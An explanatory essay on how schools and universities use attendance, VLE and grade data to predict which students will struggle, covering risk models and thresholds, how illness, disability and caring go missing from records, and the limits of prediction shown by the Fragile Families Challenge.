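# What student data leaves out, and how human review can bring it back into a decision

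## What educational records contain and what is decided from them

Many schools and universities now use the data they hold on students to judge who is likely to fail, leave or stop attending. Universities usually call this learning analytics, while American school districts speak of early warning systems. Staff or software check a student's record, meaning the data that the institution holds on the student and can feed to a rule or a statistical model. The institution may then send the student a friendly email or a formal warning, and in some cases may take away the student's place on the course.

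Educational records mostly show what a student did, such as missing nine seminars or handing in an essay four days late. They seldom give the reason. Illness, disability and caring duties ("circumstances", for short) can change what decision would be fair, but they are mostly missing from the data. A person who looks into the case may discover them. It is harder than it sounds to tell whether that person then makes a better decision than one based on the data alone.

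Two hypothetical students on the same course have each attended 62% of classes, handed in two of five assignments late, and seen their marks fall from 64 to 51. Student A is caring for a sick parent, while Student B has lost interest in the course.

### Four kinds of data

Attendance marks come from a teacher with a register or from a machine. The *Student attendance and engagement monitoring policy and procedure* (2025) of UKCBC, a British higher-education college, provides for ID cards and for manual registers that students sign. It also allows the use of touch-in data, which records when a student's card opened the door of a building. This is evidence that the student was in the building, but not necessarily in the class. The University of Gloucestershire's *Student Guide to Learning Analytics and Attendance* (2026) allows students to check in through a phone app, with location sharing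 optional.

American schools often code absences as excused or unexcused, and the code carries some information. Peetz Stephens (2026) reported in the trade newspaper Education Week on an analysis of Indiana attendance data from 2015–16 to 2023–24. The researchers found that counting excused and unexcused absences separately could help schools identify pupils before they miss many days. *Absenteeism May Hurt Academics Long Before It Becomes ‘Chronic’* (Blad, 2026) describes a study of some 9,000 Boston pupils in which unexcused absences were the better predictor of failure in English, but total absences were the better predictor in mathematics. The researchers guessed that this was because mathematics lessons build on each other, so even a keen pupil who was off sick comes back behind.

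The online system records the time at which a student uploads each piece of work, and lateness is the gap between that time and the deadline.

The third kind is activity in the virtual learning environment (VLE), the website where an institution puts its course materials, such as Blackboard or Moodle. UWE Bristol's *Learner Analytics privacy notice* lists what the university counts towards an engagement score, including logging on to Blackboard, clicking to view content, opening a recorded lecture, borrowing a library book, printing, and logging in to a university computer. These counts are only a loose measure of study, because a student who downloads a term's reading in one evening and works offline will look idle for weeks.

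Past marks come from tutors or automatic marking, and they are the only one of the four kinds to contain a judgement of the work itself. They also arrive late, since a mark for an October essay may not exist until November, when the attendance data already covers two months.

Institutions combine these sources, and the combination can change for reasons unrelated to the students. In *LA Story*, Henry and Weiss Johnson describe how City, University of London had just introduced swipe cards when the pandemic moved teaching online. City used VLE activity to compensate for the missing attendance data. They also found that comparing students across courses worked badly because courses use the VLE so differently, and they settled on comparing each student with others on the same module.

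### What one student's row holds

Few institutions publish their student data, so the best public example of student records is a research dataset from the Open University, a large British distance-learning university. *Open University Learning Analytics dataset* (Kuzilek, Hlosta and Zdrahal, 2017) describes the data, which covers 22 runs of seven modules (courses) in 2013 and 2014. The main table has 32,593 rows, each for one student on one run of a module, and an identifier links it to the other tables.

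| Table | What it holds for one student |
|---|---|
| Student information | Module and run; gender; region; highest previous qualification; deprivation band of the home area; age band; earlier attempts at the module; credits under study; whether the student has declared a disability; final result |
| Registration | Day of registration and, for those who left, day of withdrawal |
| Assessments | Day of submission; mark from 0 to 100 (below 40 is a fail); whether the mark carries over from an earlier attempt |
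| VLE activity | For each day and each item of material, the number of clicks |

The dataset has no attendance column, as one would expect of a distance university, and the nearest substitute is its 10.7 million rows of click counts. It has no column for lateness either, so an analyst has to work it out from the submission day and the deadline, which is in a separate table. If a student never submits an assignment, the dataset has no entry for it. Disability is recorded in a single field, which depends on the student having declared it, and there are no fields for illness or caring responsibilities.

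The dataset's compilers picked modules with a significant number of failing students, so its results are probably worse than those of the university as a whole. *Utilizing grid search cross-validation with adaptive boosting for augmenting performance*, a later study that trained models on the data, reports that 31% withdrew, 22% failed, 38% passed and 9% passed with distinction. To protect privacy, the compilers also required at least five records to share any combination of gender, age band, region, deprivation band, education and disability. The public version underrepresents students with unusual combinations, partly because the compilers set their software to favor deleting outliers over blurring the categories. The number of students fell from 38,239 to 32,593.

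### From past students to a flag

To turn records like these into a prediction, an analyst goes through roughly the following steps.

1. Choose the outcome to predict, say failing the module.
2. Choose a point in the year and the features, which are the items of the record that the model will take as inputs. Only data that exists by that point can go in.
3. Collect past students whose outcome the institution already knows.
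4. Let software search for the formula that best links the features to the outcome among those students.
5. Test the formula on other past students whom the software has not used in the search.
6. Put the current students' features into the formula.

The result for each current student is a risk score, an estimate of how likely that student is to fail. A common formula is logistic regression. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the products up to a total z, and squeezes z into the range from 0 to 1:

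risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose the search produced these (made-up) weights:

z = 2 − 0.05 × attendance % + 0.4 × late assignments + 0.08 × fall in marks

For Student A, the score is 2 − 3.1 + 0.8 + 1.04 = 0.74, which gives a risk of about 68%. Student B has the same figures and therefore the same score. A student with 95% attendance, no late work and steady marks would have a risk of about 6%. If the model is well calibrated, a 68% risk means that about 68 in 100 past students with similar records failed.

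Other methods replace the weighted sum with a more flexible model. *Utilizing random forest algorithm for early detection of academic underperformance*, for example, used the Open University data to train a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts students by a series of questions about their features. The inputs and the kind of output stay much the same.

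Someone has to set a threshold before a score can be used. Students above it are flagged, which brings them to a member of staff's attention. Blad reported that Tiffany Wu, the Boston study's lead author, compared choosing the threshold to tuning a smoke detector, which has to catch a fire early without going off every time someone makes toast. One way to choose is to compare how bad the two possible mistakes are. If missing a student in trouble is nine times as bad as sending an unneeded email, it makes sense to flag everyone whose risk is above 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%.

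Staff time also matters. Henry and Weiss Johnson report that about 20% of students at City were at times flagged "red". At a university of 20,000, that would be about 4,000 students, and City has one engagement officer for each of its six schools.

A fixed rule doesn't have to be fitted to past data, and students can check for themselves which side of the line they are on. For example, SGS College's *Higher education attendance engagement policy* (2023) called for intervention when attendance fell below 80% on certain degree-level courses. Students A and B, at 62%, are both well below that. The drawback is that such a rule uses only one number, and its threshold may be little more than custom. American schools generally count a pupil as chronically absent after missing 10% of school days. When Wu, Weiland and Staines (2026) compared absence rates with later test scores, the thresholds that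 performed best were lower, at about 7–8% in pre-kindergarten and kindergarten and 3–6% in elementary and middle school. They judged thresholds by Youden's J, which adds the share of at-risk pupils a threshold flags to the share of other pupils it doesn't flag, and subtracts one. This measure gives the two shares equal weight, which schools might not want to do, whether they are sending letters or imposing penalties.

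Some products fall in between. Panorama Education describes its *Attendance Forecast*, which projects a pupil's absence rate for the full year, as a linear model with fixed inputs and coefficients. It combines several inputs, as a learned model does, but their weights do not change. Panorama tells schools not to treat the forecast as the only input to a decision.

### The Absence Forecast

One example of a learned model is the Absence Forecast, which the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a right-leaning think tank, released in July 2026. According to *A New Tool Can Predict Absenteeism* (Peetz Stephens, 2026), a school district enters each pupil's monthly attendance for the past year, along with items such as absences so far this year, grade level, and eligibility for free or reduced-price lunches (a rough sign of low family income). The tool then estimates each pupil's probability of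 becoming chronically absent.

The main selling point of using earlier years' attendance data is that schools can identify students with attendance problems sooner. Nat Malkus, who helped develop a tool that does this, told Education Week that a district relying on current-year data has to wait until October to see who has a problem. Panorama's forecast ignores earlier years. It is still unclear how long a school must wait before this year's attendance is enough on its own. Lovelace, the research director of Gwinnett County Public Schools in Georgia, lists this as a question for future work in his study of absence screening.

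According to Peetz Stephens's summary of AEI's report, the model correctly predicted whether pupils would become chronically absent 88–92% of the time. AEI built one version on Indiana data and another on Rhode Island data, and each did about as well on the other state's pupils. Accuracy was also similar before and after the pandemic. These results are decent evidence that the model hasn't just learned patterns specific to one place or period.

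The headline figure needs more care. It counts the pupils for whom a yes-or-no prediction came true, and most pupils are not chronically absent. In Rhode Island the rate was 19.7% in 2025–26, down from 22.1%, according to FutureEd's *Tracking State Trends in Chronic Absenteeism* (2026). At those rates a "forecast" that no pupil at all would be chronically absent would be right about 80% of the time. (The rates in AEI's test years may have been different, so this is only a rough comparison.)

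A single accuracy figure also doesn't show which mistakes the model makes. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 pupils will be chronically absent, and a model is right about 900 of the 1,000. If all 100 mistakes are missed cases, the model finds only half of the chronically absent pupils. If they are all false alarms, it flags 300 pupils, a third of them wrongly. The Education Week article doesn't give this breakdown or say how high a probability had to be to count as a "yes". A district would want both before deciding what to do with the list. A prediction also counts as correct if it is right about whether a pupil misses a tenth of the school year, whatever the reason, so a pupil in hospital and a pupil playing truant can both be correct predictions.

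### What institutions decide

Some flags lead only to an offer of help, so a mistaken one takes up a few minutes of somebody's time. At UWE Bristol, a support adviser may see a student's engagement level and get in touch, "just to see if you are ok". The University of Gloucestershire's *Engagement and attendance policy* treats poor attendance as a possible sign that a student needs support with their wellbeing.

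A warning is more serious, because it tells the student to improve and usually stays on file, where it can count against them later. Sanctions, such as a reduced mark for late work, are more serious still. International students can face greater consequences. Under the University of Roehampton's *Attendance and engagement policy* (2024), the university may stop sponsoring a student on a Student route visa who doesn't attend, and it reports this to the immigration authorities.

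Attendance and engagement data can also affect students' funding. Roehampton uses it to assess whether students meet the attendance requirements of the Student Loans Company, the public body that pays out student finance in the UK. Finally, the university may withdraw students from a taught course if they are not attending or not submitting work.

In these examples, the learned scores are mostly used to offer help, while the most serious consequences depend on simpler tests of whether the student attended and submitted work. The underlying data is much the same. Roehampton's sources (attendance, Moodle, library resources, assignment submissions) are similar to those at UWE Bristol, where the stated result is a call from an adviser. The two uses differ because of policy, which is easier to change than a database. In an undated account, Jisc, the agency that supplies much of the digital infrastructure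 of British universities, says that Gloucestershire's analytics will never be used for assessment or punishment. In its own 2026 guide, the university promises only that the analytics will not be used in summative assessment (the marking that counts towards a result) and that no significant action will be taken about a student "without a person involved".

A single threshold works less well as the stakes rise. A 10% threshold that suits a friendly email would be unreasonable for removing someone from a course, because wrongly removing a student may well be a much worse mistake than wrongly keeping one. Students A and B would both get the email, and neither has much reason to mind. Both also fall below an 80% attendance rule. If the next steps are a warning and then withdrawal, Student A could lose a degree because of the weeks spent looking after a parent.

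## How illness, disability and caring go missing from the record

The university does not know why Student A has been missing classes. Perhaps no form asked about caring, or Student A chose to keep it private, or told a counsellor whose notes never reach the course team. The database row looks the same in each case, but the remedy is different. For example, a new question on the enrolment form won't help if the student doesn't want to answer it. Other facts enter the record but disappear when somebody adds them into a total.

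### Questions nobody asks

The Open University dataset has no field for caring, so a student who looks after a disabled brother could tell every tutor about it and their row in the data would not change. A model trained on this data can't take caring into account. An analyst can't identify carers in the data either, and so can't find out how often they fail or check whether a rule disadvantages them.

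The Department for Education's *Working together to improve school attendance* (2026), statutory guidance for schools and local authorities in England, requires schools to record young carers in the school census, a regular return of pupil data to the government. It also names young carers among the groups whose attendance a school may want to analyse. A school can then find out whether its young carers miss more lessons than other pupils, if it knows who they are. That usually depends on someone telling the school, and a child who has always cooked for a sick mother may not think of this as caring.

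The census entry also describes the pupil, not the reason for each absence. When a young carer is away on a Tuesday, it doesn't show whether the mother was more ill that day or the child had a cold.

### What students keep to themselves

A "no" in the Open University's disability field can mean that the student isn't disabled or that the student didn't say.

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 students are disabled and that 120 of them declare it. The university's figures will show that 12% of students are disabled instead of 20%, and 80 of the 880 students marked "no" will be disabled. Suppose also that disabled students fail 30% of the time, whether or not they declare, and that other students fail 20% of the time. The failure rate among those marked "no" will be (80 × 0.30 + 800 × 0.20) / 880, or about 21%. This is so close to the 20% rate for students who aren't disabled that nobody looking at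 the totals would notice a problem. But a model that used only this field would give each of the 80 undeclared disabled students a 21% risk of failing, when their actual rate is 30%.

Declaring a disability can bring extra time in exams or other adjustments, so disabled students who declare may do better than those who don't. The disability field would then partly measure who got help. Changes over time are also hard to interpret. If the share of students declaring a disability rises from 12% to 15%, there may be more disabled students, or disabled students may have become more willing to declare.

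Students can have good reasons for keeping quiet. *Student perspectives on their digital footprint in virtual learning environments* (Rakow, Upsher and colleagues, 2023) reports on 12 focus groups held in 2020 with 44 undergraduates from three UK universities. One student said a personal tutor had told them off in front of other students for not looking at something on the VLE. The student had personal reasons for the inactivity and did not want to discuss them. The tutor's data was presumably correct, and the tutor did raise the matter, but a public rebuke is a poor way to learn about a student's personal circumstances.

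### What another office knows

Sometimes a member of staff knows the reason but isn't the person making the decision. If Student A tells a university counsellor about the parent's illness, the counsellor will normally keep it confidential, so the course team sees only the missed classes.

This separation is more than a technical fault, because many students would tell a counsellor less if they thought the notes fed an engagement score. A student in one of Rakow and colleagues' focus groups felt that it would be a "breach of trust" for a personal tutor to look at their VLE data and judge them on it. A student who feels that way about clicks would surely object more to the use of counselling notes.

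When a pupil is off sick, staff in English schools enter code I in the attendance register. The Department for Education advises that schools should need medical evidence for this in only a minority of cases. Where a pupil's health needs are complex, long-term or frequently recurring, the school can ask for evidence to plan support. A consultant's letter may then be kept in the pupil's support file, while the register shows only repeated I codes.

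Schools also have to send the local authority two lists. One names pupils on code I whom the school expects to miss 15 school days through sickness, in a row or in total, so that the school and the authority can agree how to keep up their education. The other names pupils who fail to attend regularly, or who have missed 10 school days in a row, where the school has used one of the codes for unauthorised absence. An official can usually tell a sick pupil from one whose absence nobody has explained by checking both lists, but not from the absence percentage alone.

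### How illness counts towards persistent absence

That percentage is what the best-known measure of absence uses. English schools record attendance by the session, which is half a day. Under the definition in the Department for Education's *Pupil absence in schools in England*, a pupil who misses 10% or more of possible sessions is a persistent absentee. The sum makes no distinction between authorised absence, such as illness, and unauthorised absence, such as truancy:

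absence rate = (authorised + unauthorised sessions missed) / possible sessions

Take four invented pupils in an autumn term of 14 weeks, which has 140 sessions.

| Reason for absence | Sessions missed | Authorised? | Absence rate | Persistently absent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight days off with pneumonia | 16 | Yes | 11.4% | Yes |
| Hospital treatment every Wednesday afternoon | 14 | Yes | 10.0% | Yes |
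| Eight days of truancy | 16 | No | 11.4% | Yes |
| Six days of truancy | 12 | No | 8.6% | No |

Anyone who looks only at the last column will put the child with pneumonia in the same group as one truant and miss the other truant. The grouping also depends on the period measured. In a term of this length, seven days of illness are enough to put a pupil in that group, but over a full school year of 190 days it takes 19.

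In the autumn term of 2025/26, 18.10% of pupils in England, or about 1.29 million children, were persistently absent. The Department for Education's *Pupil attendance in schools* (2026) gives a similar rate of 18.63% for the school year up to 13 February. Over the autumn term, pupils missed 6.47% of all sessions. They missed 3.37% of sessions because of illness, which was just over half of all absence (52%). These averages don't show how many of the 1.29 million would fall below the threshold for persistent absence if schools didn't count illness, but it could be many.

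The American threshold for chronic absence works in much the same way, because excused absences also count towards the 10%. In a school year of about 180 days, a pupil reaches the threshold after missing 18 days, and could have spent all of them in hospital.

One sensible reason to count all absences together is that the child with pneumonia missed the same lessons as the truant and may need as much help to catch up, as the Boston findings on mathematics suggest. When a pupil's absence passes 10%, the Department for Education tells schools and local authorities to offer targeted support and to consider the reasons sensitively before turning to punishment. In its guidance, the department also rejects expecting less of pupils with long-term conditions, because they have the same right to an education as everyone else.

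An absence total leaves out the reasons for absence, which becomes a problem if someone reuses it to decide who is at fault. English law takes those reasons into account by giving parents a defence against prosecution if they can prove that ill health or "any unavoidable cause" kept the pupil from attending. The defences do not name caring for a relative, so a young carer's family might have to argue that it was unavoidable.

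Schools can still separate the reasons for absence because the register keeps a code for every session, and under the guidance, they should look for patterns in how staff use the codes. This is harder for a model if the analyst gives it "attendance %" as a feature, because the percentage leaves out the reasons.

Keeping the codes would help only to the extent that they are accurate. Schools Week's *heatwaves and illness take their toll as annual school attendance falls* reports that illness absence in England was almost 25% higher on Fridays. It's hard to think of a medical explanation for that. Some parents may be more willing to keep a mildly ill child at home just before the weekend, and some children reported ill may not be. Real illness can also go unrecorded. Code O is for absence in "other or unknown circumstances", so a child who was ill but whose family never rang the school can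 end up with the same code as a truant.

The outcomes that universities try to predict can also leave out illness, disability and caring. *Being more human* (Parkes, Benkwitz and colleagues, 2020) criticizes the standard British measures of student retention for leaving no room for complicated lives. It quotes a 2007 definition of completion that allows a student no more than one consecutive year out of higher education. A student who took two consecutive years out for cancer treatment, then came back and got a first, would not meet it. The article is an argument and has no data on how many students this affects. The Open University dataset has the same weakness, because its outcome column gives no reason for any of the withdrawals.

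### One box for a condition that comes and goes

A student with Crohn's disease, a bowel condition that flares up and subsides, might declare a disability in September, feel well until November, and then spend three weeks mostly in bed. The disability field reads "yes" throughout. That is accurate, but it doesn't show how ill the student was in November, which is what matters for a late November essay.

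Suppose the analyst adds a disability feature with a weight of 0.3 to the made-up formula from the previous section. The feature adds 0.3 to z in September, when the student is well, and 0.3 in November, when the student can hardly get up. Even with this feature, if attendance falls by 35 percentage points during the flare-up, that adds 0.05 × 35 = 1.75 to z, just as it would for a student who stayed in bed by choice. The analyst could add another feature that combined disability with the drop in attendance, but it would apply to every disabled student whose attendance fell, including one who had stopped caring about the course.

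Code I is coarse too, since it covers both a cold and a course of chemotherapy. Counting sick days over a longer period makes a recurring illness visible, though not what the illness is. Schools have to report pupils whose sick days will reach 15 in total, not just those with one long illness, so a child who misses three days a month will qualify by the fifth month.

Universities have no equally standard count. In *Beyond the Headcount*, AHEP, a professional association for university staff, calls a single attendance metric "a blunt instrument" that fails to reflect personal circumstances. It suggests metrics that account for "life load" as well as the structure and level of the course. This is a reasonable aim, but a university can only adjust for a student's life load if it can find out about it.

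### Study and attendance that leave no trace

In all these cases the record lacks the reason for what a student did, and it can also be wrong about whether the student did anything. Some of the students who spoke to Rakow and colleagues downloaded their materials and worked offline, or used materials from outside the VLE, and worried that this made them look lazy. One student kept the VLE open all day in a background tab, which would make them look busier than they were. Offline work may be more common among students who are ill or caring for someone, who have to fit in their reading at a bedside or in a waiting room. We can't tell from these focus groups, because the students were volunteers and the researchers asked only one question about the data trail, as part of a wider discussion of the VLE and wellbeing.

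Attendance data can have the same problem. In Times Higher Education's *Will learning analytics empower or entrap students and academics?* (2017), Janet Read, a professor at the University of Central Lancashire, describes how a UK university withdrew her son, a first-year mathematics student, for poor attendance with two teaching weeks left. The university had just installed a system for scanning student cards, but he hadn't had a card in the first semester. For those months, the system could not have recorded any lecture he attended, so attending and missing a lecture would have left the same blank. This is a parent's account, and Read does not claim that the data was simply wrong. Her son had also stopped handing in his weekly worksheets, and she accepts that he may have left anyway.

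In another part of the same feature, Anna Wilson and Cate Watson describe a study of an online master's module for practising schoolteachers at the University of Stirling. The researchers compared activity data, such as clicks, with the learning they could see in students' blog posts, short essays and forum discussions. Some students learned a lot despite activity so low that an automated system would probably have predicted failure, while others were very active online and did not do well. The comparison is useful, although the article gives no numbers and teachers taking a master's degree are not typical students.

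In a paper in *Studies in Higher Education*, Elva Retnawati, a PhD student at Huazhong University of Science and Technology in China, argues that "participation" can mean many things and that universities rarely define it consistently, according to Times Higher Education's *Tracking student engagement data ‘complex and contested’* (2026). Data on logins, attendance and page views misses offline study, learning from friends, and reflection. Students may look inactive because of poor internet access, a timetable clash or mental health difficulties, or because they object to being monitored. Others may click around mainly to look involved. Retnawati concludes that such data captures "only a narrow slice of learning activity" and could disadvantage students who don't study in the expected way. She wants universities to use it alongside other evidence, including students' own reports and conversations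 with them.

The article's argument is about what the data can mean. It mentions no sample of students and no measure of how often a university misreads one, and it doesn't compare participation data with what students had learned. The argument supports the claim that a low count can mislead, but it doesn't show whether this happens to one inactive-looking student in three or one in thirty. Self-reports may not be more accurate, since a student who has lost interest in the course has a motive to hide it.

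### When the record is the first sign of illness

The same data can also bring an illness to light. A student whose attendance suddenly falls may be depressed and have told nobody, and the fall may be the only thing that prompts someone to ask. In its guidance, the Department for Education describes absence as often "a symptom of wider issues", and asks schools to look for patterns early and then talk to the pupil and the family about what is behind them. Schools Week reports that the government also plans new tools to give schools data on individual pupils so they can spot concerns earlier.

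The English statistics suggest that absence does, on average, point towards health and disability. Schools put a large share of absence down to illness. Pupils with an education, health and care plan (a legal document setting out support for a child with special educational needs or disabilities) are almost eight times as likely as pupils with no identified needs to miss half or more of their sessions. Pupils who get special educational needs support without a plan are almost four times as likely. A school that looked into its most absent pupils would therefore find many whose needs affected their attendance. But schools must already have known about these needs to count them, so the figures don't measure how often absence leads a school to a problem it hadn't heard about.

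Some students want staff to notice them, and one student in focus groups held by Rakow and colleagues wished lecturers would use the data more. The student thought that if someone who normally got good grades failed to submit an assignment, a lecturer could see that something might be wrong and offer help. This student attended lectures with 400 people and felt like one of a herd. Much the same information embarrassed the student whose tutor complained about the VLE, and the difference lies mostly in what staff do with it.

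A change from a student's own past record is more informative here than a low average. Attendance of 62% over ten weeks could mean 62% every week, or 95% for the first five weeks and 29% for the next five. The second pattern gives an adviser a good reason to ask what happened in week six, though the student may simply have lost interest or found a job. Looking for a drop also misses students whose attendance doesn't change. A student who has been ill since before the course began may have low attendance from the start, and a carer who gets to every class on four hours' sleep will look fine until the marks come in.

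Somebody also has to act on the warning signs in the data. The system at Read's son's university was supposed to show staff who was struggling, and its data showed him attending no classes. By her account, the university waited six weeks or more into the teaching term before it sent the first automatic email. None of his five lecturers got in touch when his worksheets stopped coming in, and Read suspects they thought tracking students was now the system's job. If staff had phoned him in the second week, they would have learned whether he was missing lectures or just didn't have a card.

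## Students who look identical in the data

Students A and B both have a 68% risk of failing under the made-up formula in the first section. A better formula using the same features would also give them equal risks, because a model always gives the same number for the same list of feature values. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, call people "observationally identical" if they have the same values on every feature the model uses. A more flexible method, such as a random forest, has the same limit, because two students with the same feature values end up in the same place in every tree.

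Whether two students look identical in the data depends on the features used as well as on the students. Students A and B might look different if the analyst replaced the 62% with weekly figures. Two pupils with the same absence percentage might also look different if the model received their register codes.

Exact matches become rare once a model has many features. Even ten yes/no features allow 1,024 different records. The definition still applies because it covers everyone who could have a given record, not just this year's students.

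### Irreducible error and learning error

Imagine a very large group of students who all have Student A's record. Some will fail and some will pass, but the model has to give them all the same score. If we judge forecasts by their squared error (the gap between forecast and outcome, multiplied by itself), the best score is the share of the group who fail. A forecast for one student can then be wrong because the student's result is far from the group's average, or because the model has the wrong average. Lundberg and colleagues use a standard formula that splits the expected squared error into these two parts:

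E[(Y − f̂_S(X))²] = E[V(Y | X)] + E[(f̂_S(X) − E(Y | X))²]

- Y is the outcome, here 1 if the student fails and 0 if the student passes.
- X is the list of the student's feature values.
- S is the sample of past students used to train the model, and f̂_S is the formula that the software learned from them. f̂_S(X) is therefore the student's risk score.
- E stands for an average over students and over the training samples that the analyst might have drawn.
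- E(Y | X) is the average outcome among students with the same feature values, which here means the true share of them who fail.
- V(Y | X) is the variance within that group, or the average squared distance between a student's outcome and the group's average.

The left side is the prediction error. The first term on the right is the irreducible error, and the second is the learning error.

The two parts simply add up, which can be shown by splitting the gap Y − f̂_S(X) into [Y − E(Y | X)] + [E(Y | X) − f̂_S(X)]. Squaring this gives the two squares plus a cross term, twice the product of the brackets. Within a group of identical students, and for a given training sample, the second bracket is the same for everyone. The first bracket averages zero because it measures distances from the group's own average. The cross term therefore also averages zero, provided that the software wasn't trained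 on the students being predicted.

A larger sample of past students or a better algorithm can shrink only the learning error. The irreducible error is fixed only for a given set of features and a given outcome, so the analyst has to change one of them to change it. Some of this error may be luck, but some of it comes from ordinary facts that the student and a few friends know. A tutor who looks only at the same figures as the algorithm faces the same limit.

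### What one missing fact is worth

Suppose that 100 students have the same record and 60 of them fail. The best forecast is 0.6 for everyone. It misses by 0.4 for each of the 60 who fail and by 0.6 for each of the 40 who pass:

(60 × 0.4² + 40 × 0.6²) / 100 = 0.24

All of this error is irreducible, because 0.6 is exactly the right average. A model that had wrongly learned 0.7 would have an error of 0.25. The additional 0.01 (0.1²) would be learning error, a surprisingly small increase for an average that is ten percentage points off.

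Now suppose that 30 of the 100 had glandular fever in the autumn and have since recovered, which isn't in the record. Only 6 of these 30 fail, or 20%. Among the other 70, 54 fail, or 77%. Someone who knew about the fever could forecast 0.20 for the first group and 0.77 for the second. The errors within the two groups are 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 and 0.77 × 0.23 ≈ 0.176, so the error over all 100 students is:

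(30 × 0.16 + 70 × 0.176) / 100 ≈ 0.17

With a threshold of 50%, the model without the fever information flags all 100 students, 40 of whom would have passed. Adding that information reduces the flags to only the 70, with 16 false alarms and 6 missed cases, so the number of mistakes falls from 40 to 22.

The original forecast of 0.6 was perfectly calibrated, since 60 in 100 students did fail. A calibration check would therefore not show that the forecast was three times the failure rate of the students who had recovered.

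I chose these numbers so that knowing about the fever would improve the forecast a lot. If 17 of the 30 and 43 of the 70 had failed, it would have reduced the error only from 0.24 to 0.2395. An illness can be very important in a student's life and still barely improve a forecast.

### The Fragile Families Challenge

Irreducible error is hard to measure directly because nobody can observe the true averages in real data. A rougher approach is to have many people attempt the same forecast and see how close the best of them get. The Fragile Families Challenge did this with 160 teams in 2017, as Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) describe in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*.

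The data came from a study of children born in large American cities around 2000. Researchers had interviewed parents, teachers and children, visited the families' homes and tested the children. The teams received 12,942 features for each of 4,242 families, covering the child's life from birth to age 9. They also received outcomes at age 15 for half of the families and had to predict them for the rest. The six outcomes included the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted.

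The organizers scored the forecasts by R-squared:

R² = 1 − (squared error of the forecasts) / (squared error of giving everyone the average)

An R² of 0 means the forecasts were no better than predicting the average, and 1 means they were perfect. In the example of the 100 students, knowing about the fever gives an R² of 1 − 0.17 / 0.24, or about 0.29. The best R² in the Challenge was 0.19 for grades at age 15, and only about 0.05 for four of the other outcomes. A simple regression with just four features did almost as well as the winners. The features were the mother's race, education and marital status at the birth, and a measure at age 9 of the outcome or something close to it.

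The teams used very different methods, but their forecasts were closer to each other than the best forecast was to the truth. The size of an error depended strongly on the family and only weakly on the method. This suggests that the algorithms weren't the main problem. It doesn't prove that the error was irreducible, because all the teams learned from the same 2,121 families and could have made the same learning error.

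The Challenge is now nine years old, but newer work on the same survey has reached a similar result. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) trained up to 15,160 models for each of 484 outcomes and got a median R² of 0.03. They used standard methods and have so far analysed only half of the families.

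A much larger sample might reduce the learning error, but the gains can be small. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest to predict who in the Netherlands would have a child within three years. Official records on about 4 million people were available for training, but the gains from adding more people became marginal after about 100,000. The best model identified 64% of those who had a child, and the five best models all missed the same 21% of these people. A fine-tuned large language model did no better than an ensemble of decision trees.

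The best model trained on a survey of fewer than 1,000 people made smaller errors than the best model trained on official records when the researchers tested both on the same people. The survey had asked people whether they intended to have children, and the millions of extra cases in the records did not make up for lacking that information.

### Interviews with forty families

Lundberg and colleagues went back to the families in the Challenge to find out what the features had missed. They started from the most accurate set of grade forecasts and considered only children whom the teams had not used for training. In each of three cities, they grouped the children by low, middle or high predicted grades. From each group they took the child who had most exceeded the forecast, the child who had fallen furthest below it, and three others at random from across the remaining range. *The origins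 of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, explains the sampling in detail.

That made 45 families. The researchers spoke to 38 of them and to two replacement families, holding 114 interviews with 73 people across the 40 families. They asked the young adults and their main caregivers about the child's whole life, especially the years from 9 to 15. The lead interviewer did not know the child's predicted or actual grades, so could not steer the conversation towards explaining them. A second interviewer, who did know, asked follow-up questions at the end.

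The paper describes three sources of irreducible error and illustrates them with four children. Grades run from 1.00 to 4.00. The figures for Bella come from Salganik and Edin's slides for a 2024 talk, *The unpredictability of life outcomes*.

| Child | Predicted | Actual | What the features lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bella | 3.06 | 1.50 | Her father's death and her mother's depression |
| Charles | 3.15 | 1.75 | A term of online schooling in the basement |
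| Lola | 3.04 | 3.75 | Help from a neighbor and relatives |
| Hennessey | 2.71 | 1.25 | How bad things were between her and her mother |

Bella and Charles were both affected by events that happened after the data ends, at age 9. Bella's father died unexpectedly, her mother became depressed, and Bella began to struggle at school. Charles attended an online school and usually worked in the dining room, where his parents could keep an eye on him. In the term that a later survey happened to ask about, he worked in the basement and often played video games instead. His mother stopped this, and his grades recovered. The researchers call such events "unmeasurable" because no survey at age 9 could have asked about them.

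The survey could have included questions about the help Lola received, but it didn't. When she was young and her mother was involved in illegal activities, an elderly neighbor got her ready for school each morning. Her grandparents provided health insurance and an address that got her into a better school, and later converted their basement so that she and her mother could move in.

For Hennessey, the survey did include the right question, but the answer options were too coarse. At age 9, asked how close she felt to her mother, she chose the lowest of four options, "not very close". In the interview she described physical fights and said her mother sometimes threw her out of the house or called the police. She once went to the principal's office in tears, and she said the staff "had no idea what was wrong with me". The survey put her in the same category as children who merely didn't get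 on with their mothers, much as a single disability field groups mild and severe conditions.

These cases make the three sources easy to understand, but they are weak evidence of how common each one is. The researchers picked many of the children because their grades were surprising. They also relied on people's memories of events years earlier, and they say only that the events may have caused the unexpected grades. Presumably many families whose children did about as well as predicted also had a death or a bitter conflict, but the paper doesn't count them.

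The interviews also didn't produce a short list of questions that would have greatly improved the forecasts, because the missing facts were different in each family. Another child's landlord had built a gym in the basement so that he could pursue his interest in fitness, and survey designers would be unlikely to think of asking every family about that.

Learning error was also a serious problem in this task. If all 12,942 features had been yes/no questions, there would have been 2^12,942 possible records, far more than the number of people who have ever lived. Even a linear model with 1,000 features and a term for every pair would have 500,500 weights to estimate from 2,121 children. A university that trains a five-feature model on 20,000 past students has much less of this problem, so if its forecasts are still poor, missing facts are a more likely reason.

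### Forecasting months ahead

One objection is that forecasting a teenager's grades from data that stops at age 9 is much harder than what schools do. A school wants to know in October who will be in trouble by June, and it already has last year's attendance. Lundberg and colleagues accept that prediction may be easier over a very short period, or when an earlier value of the outcome predicts the later one well. Cantrell and colleagues note that models used in social services often predict only weeks or months ahead, and that accuracy probably falls over longer periods.

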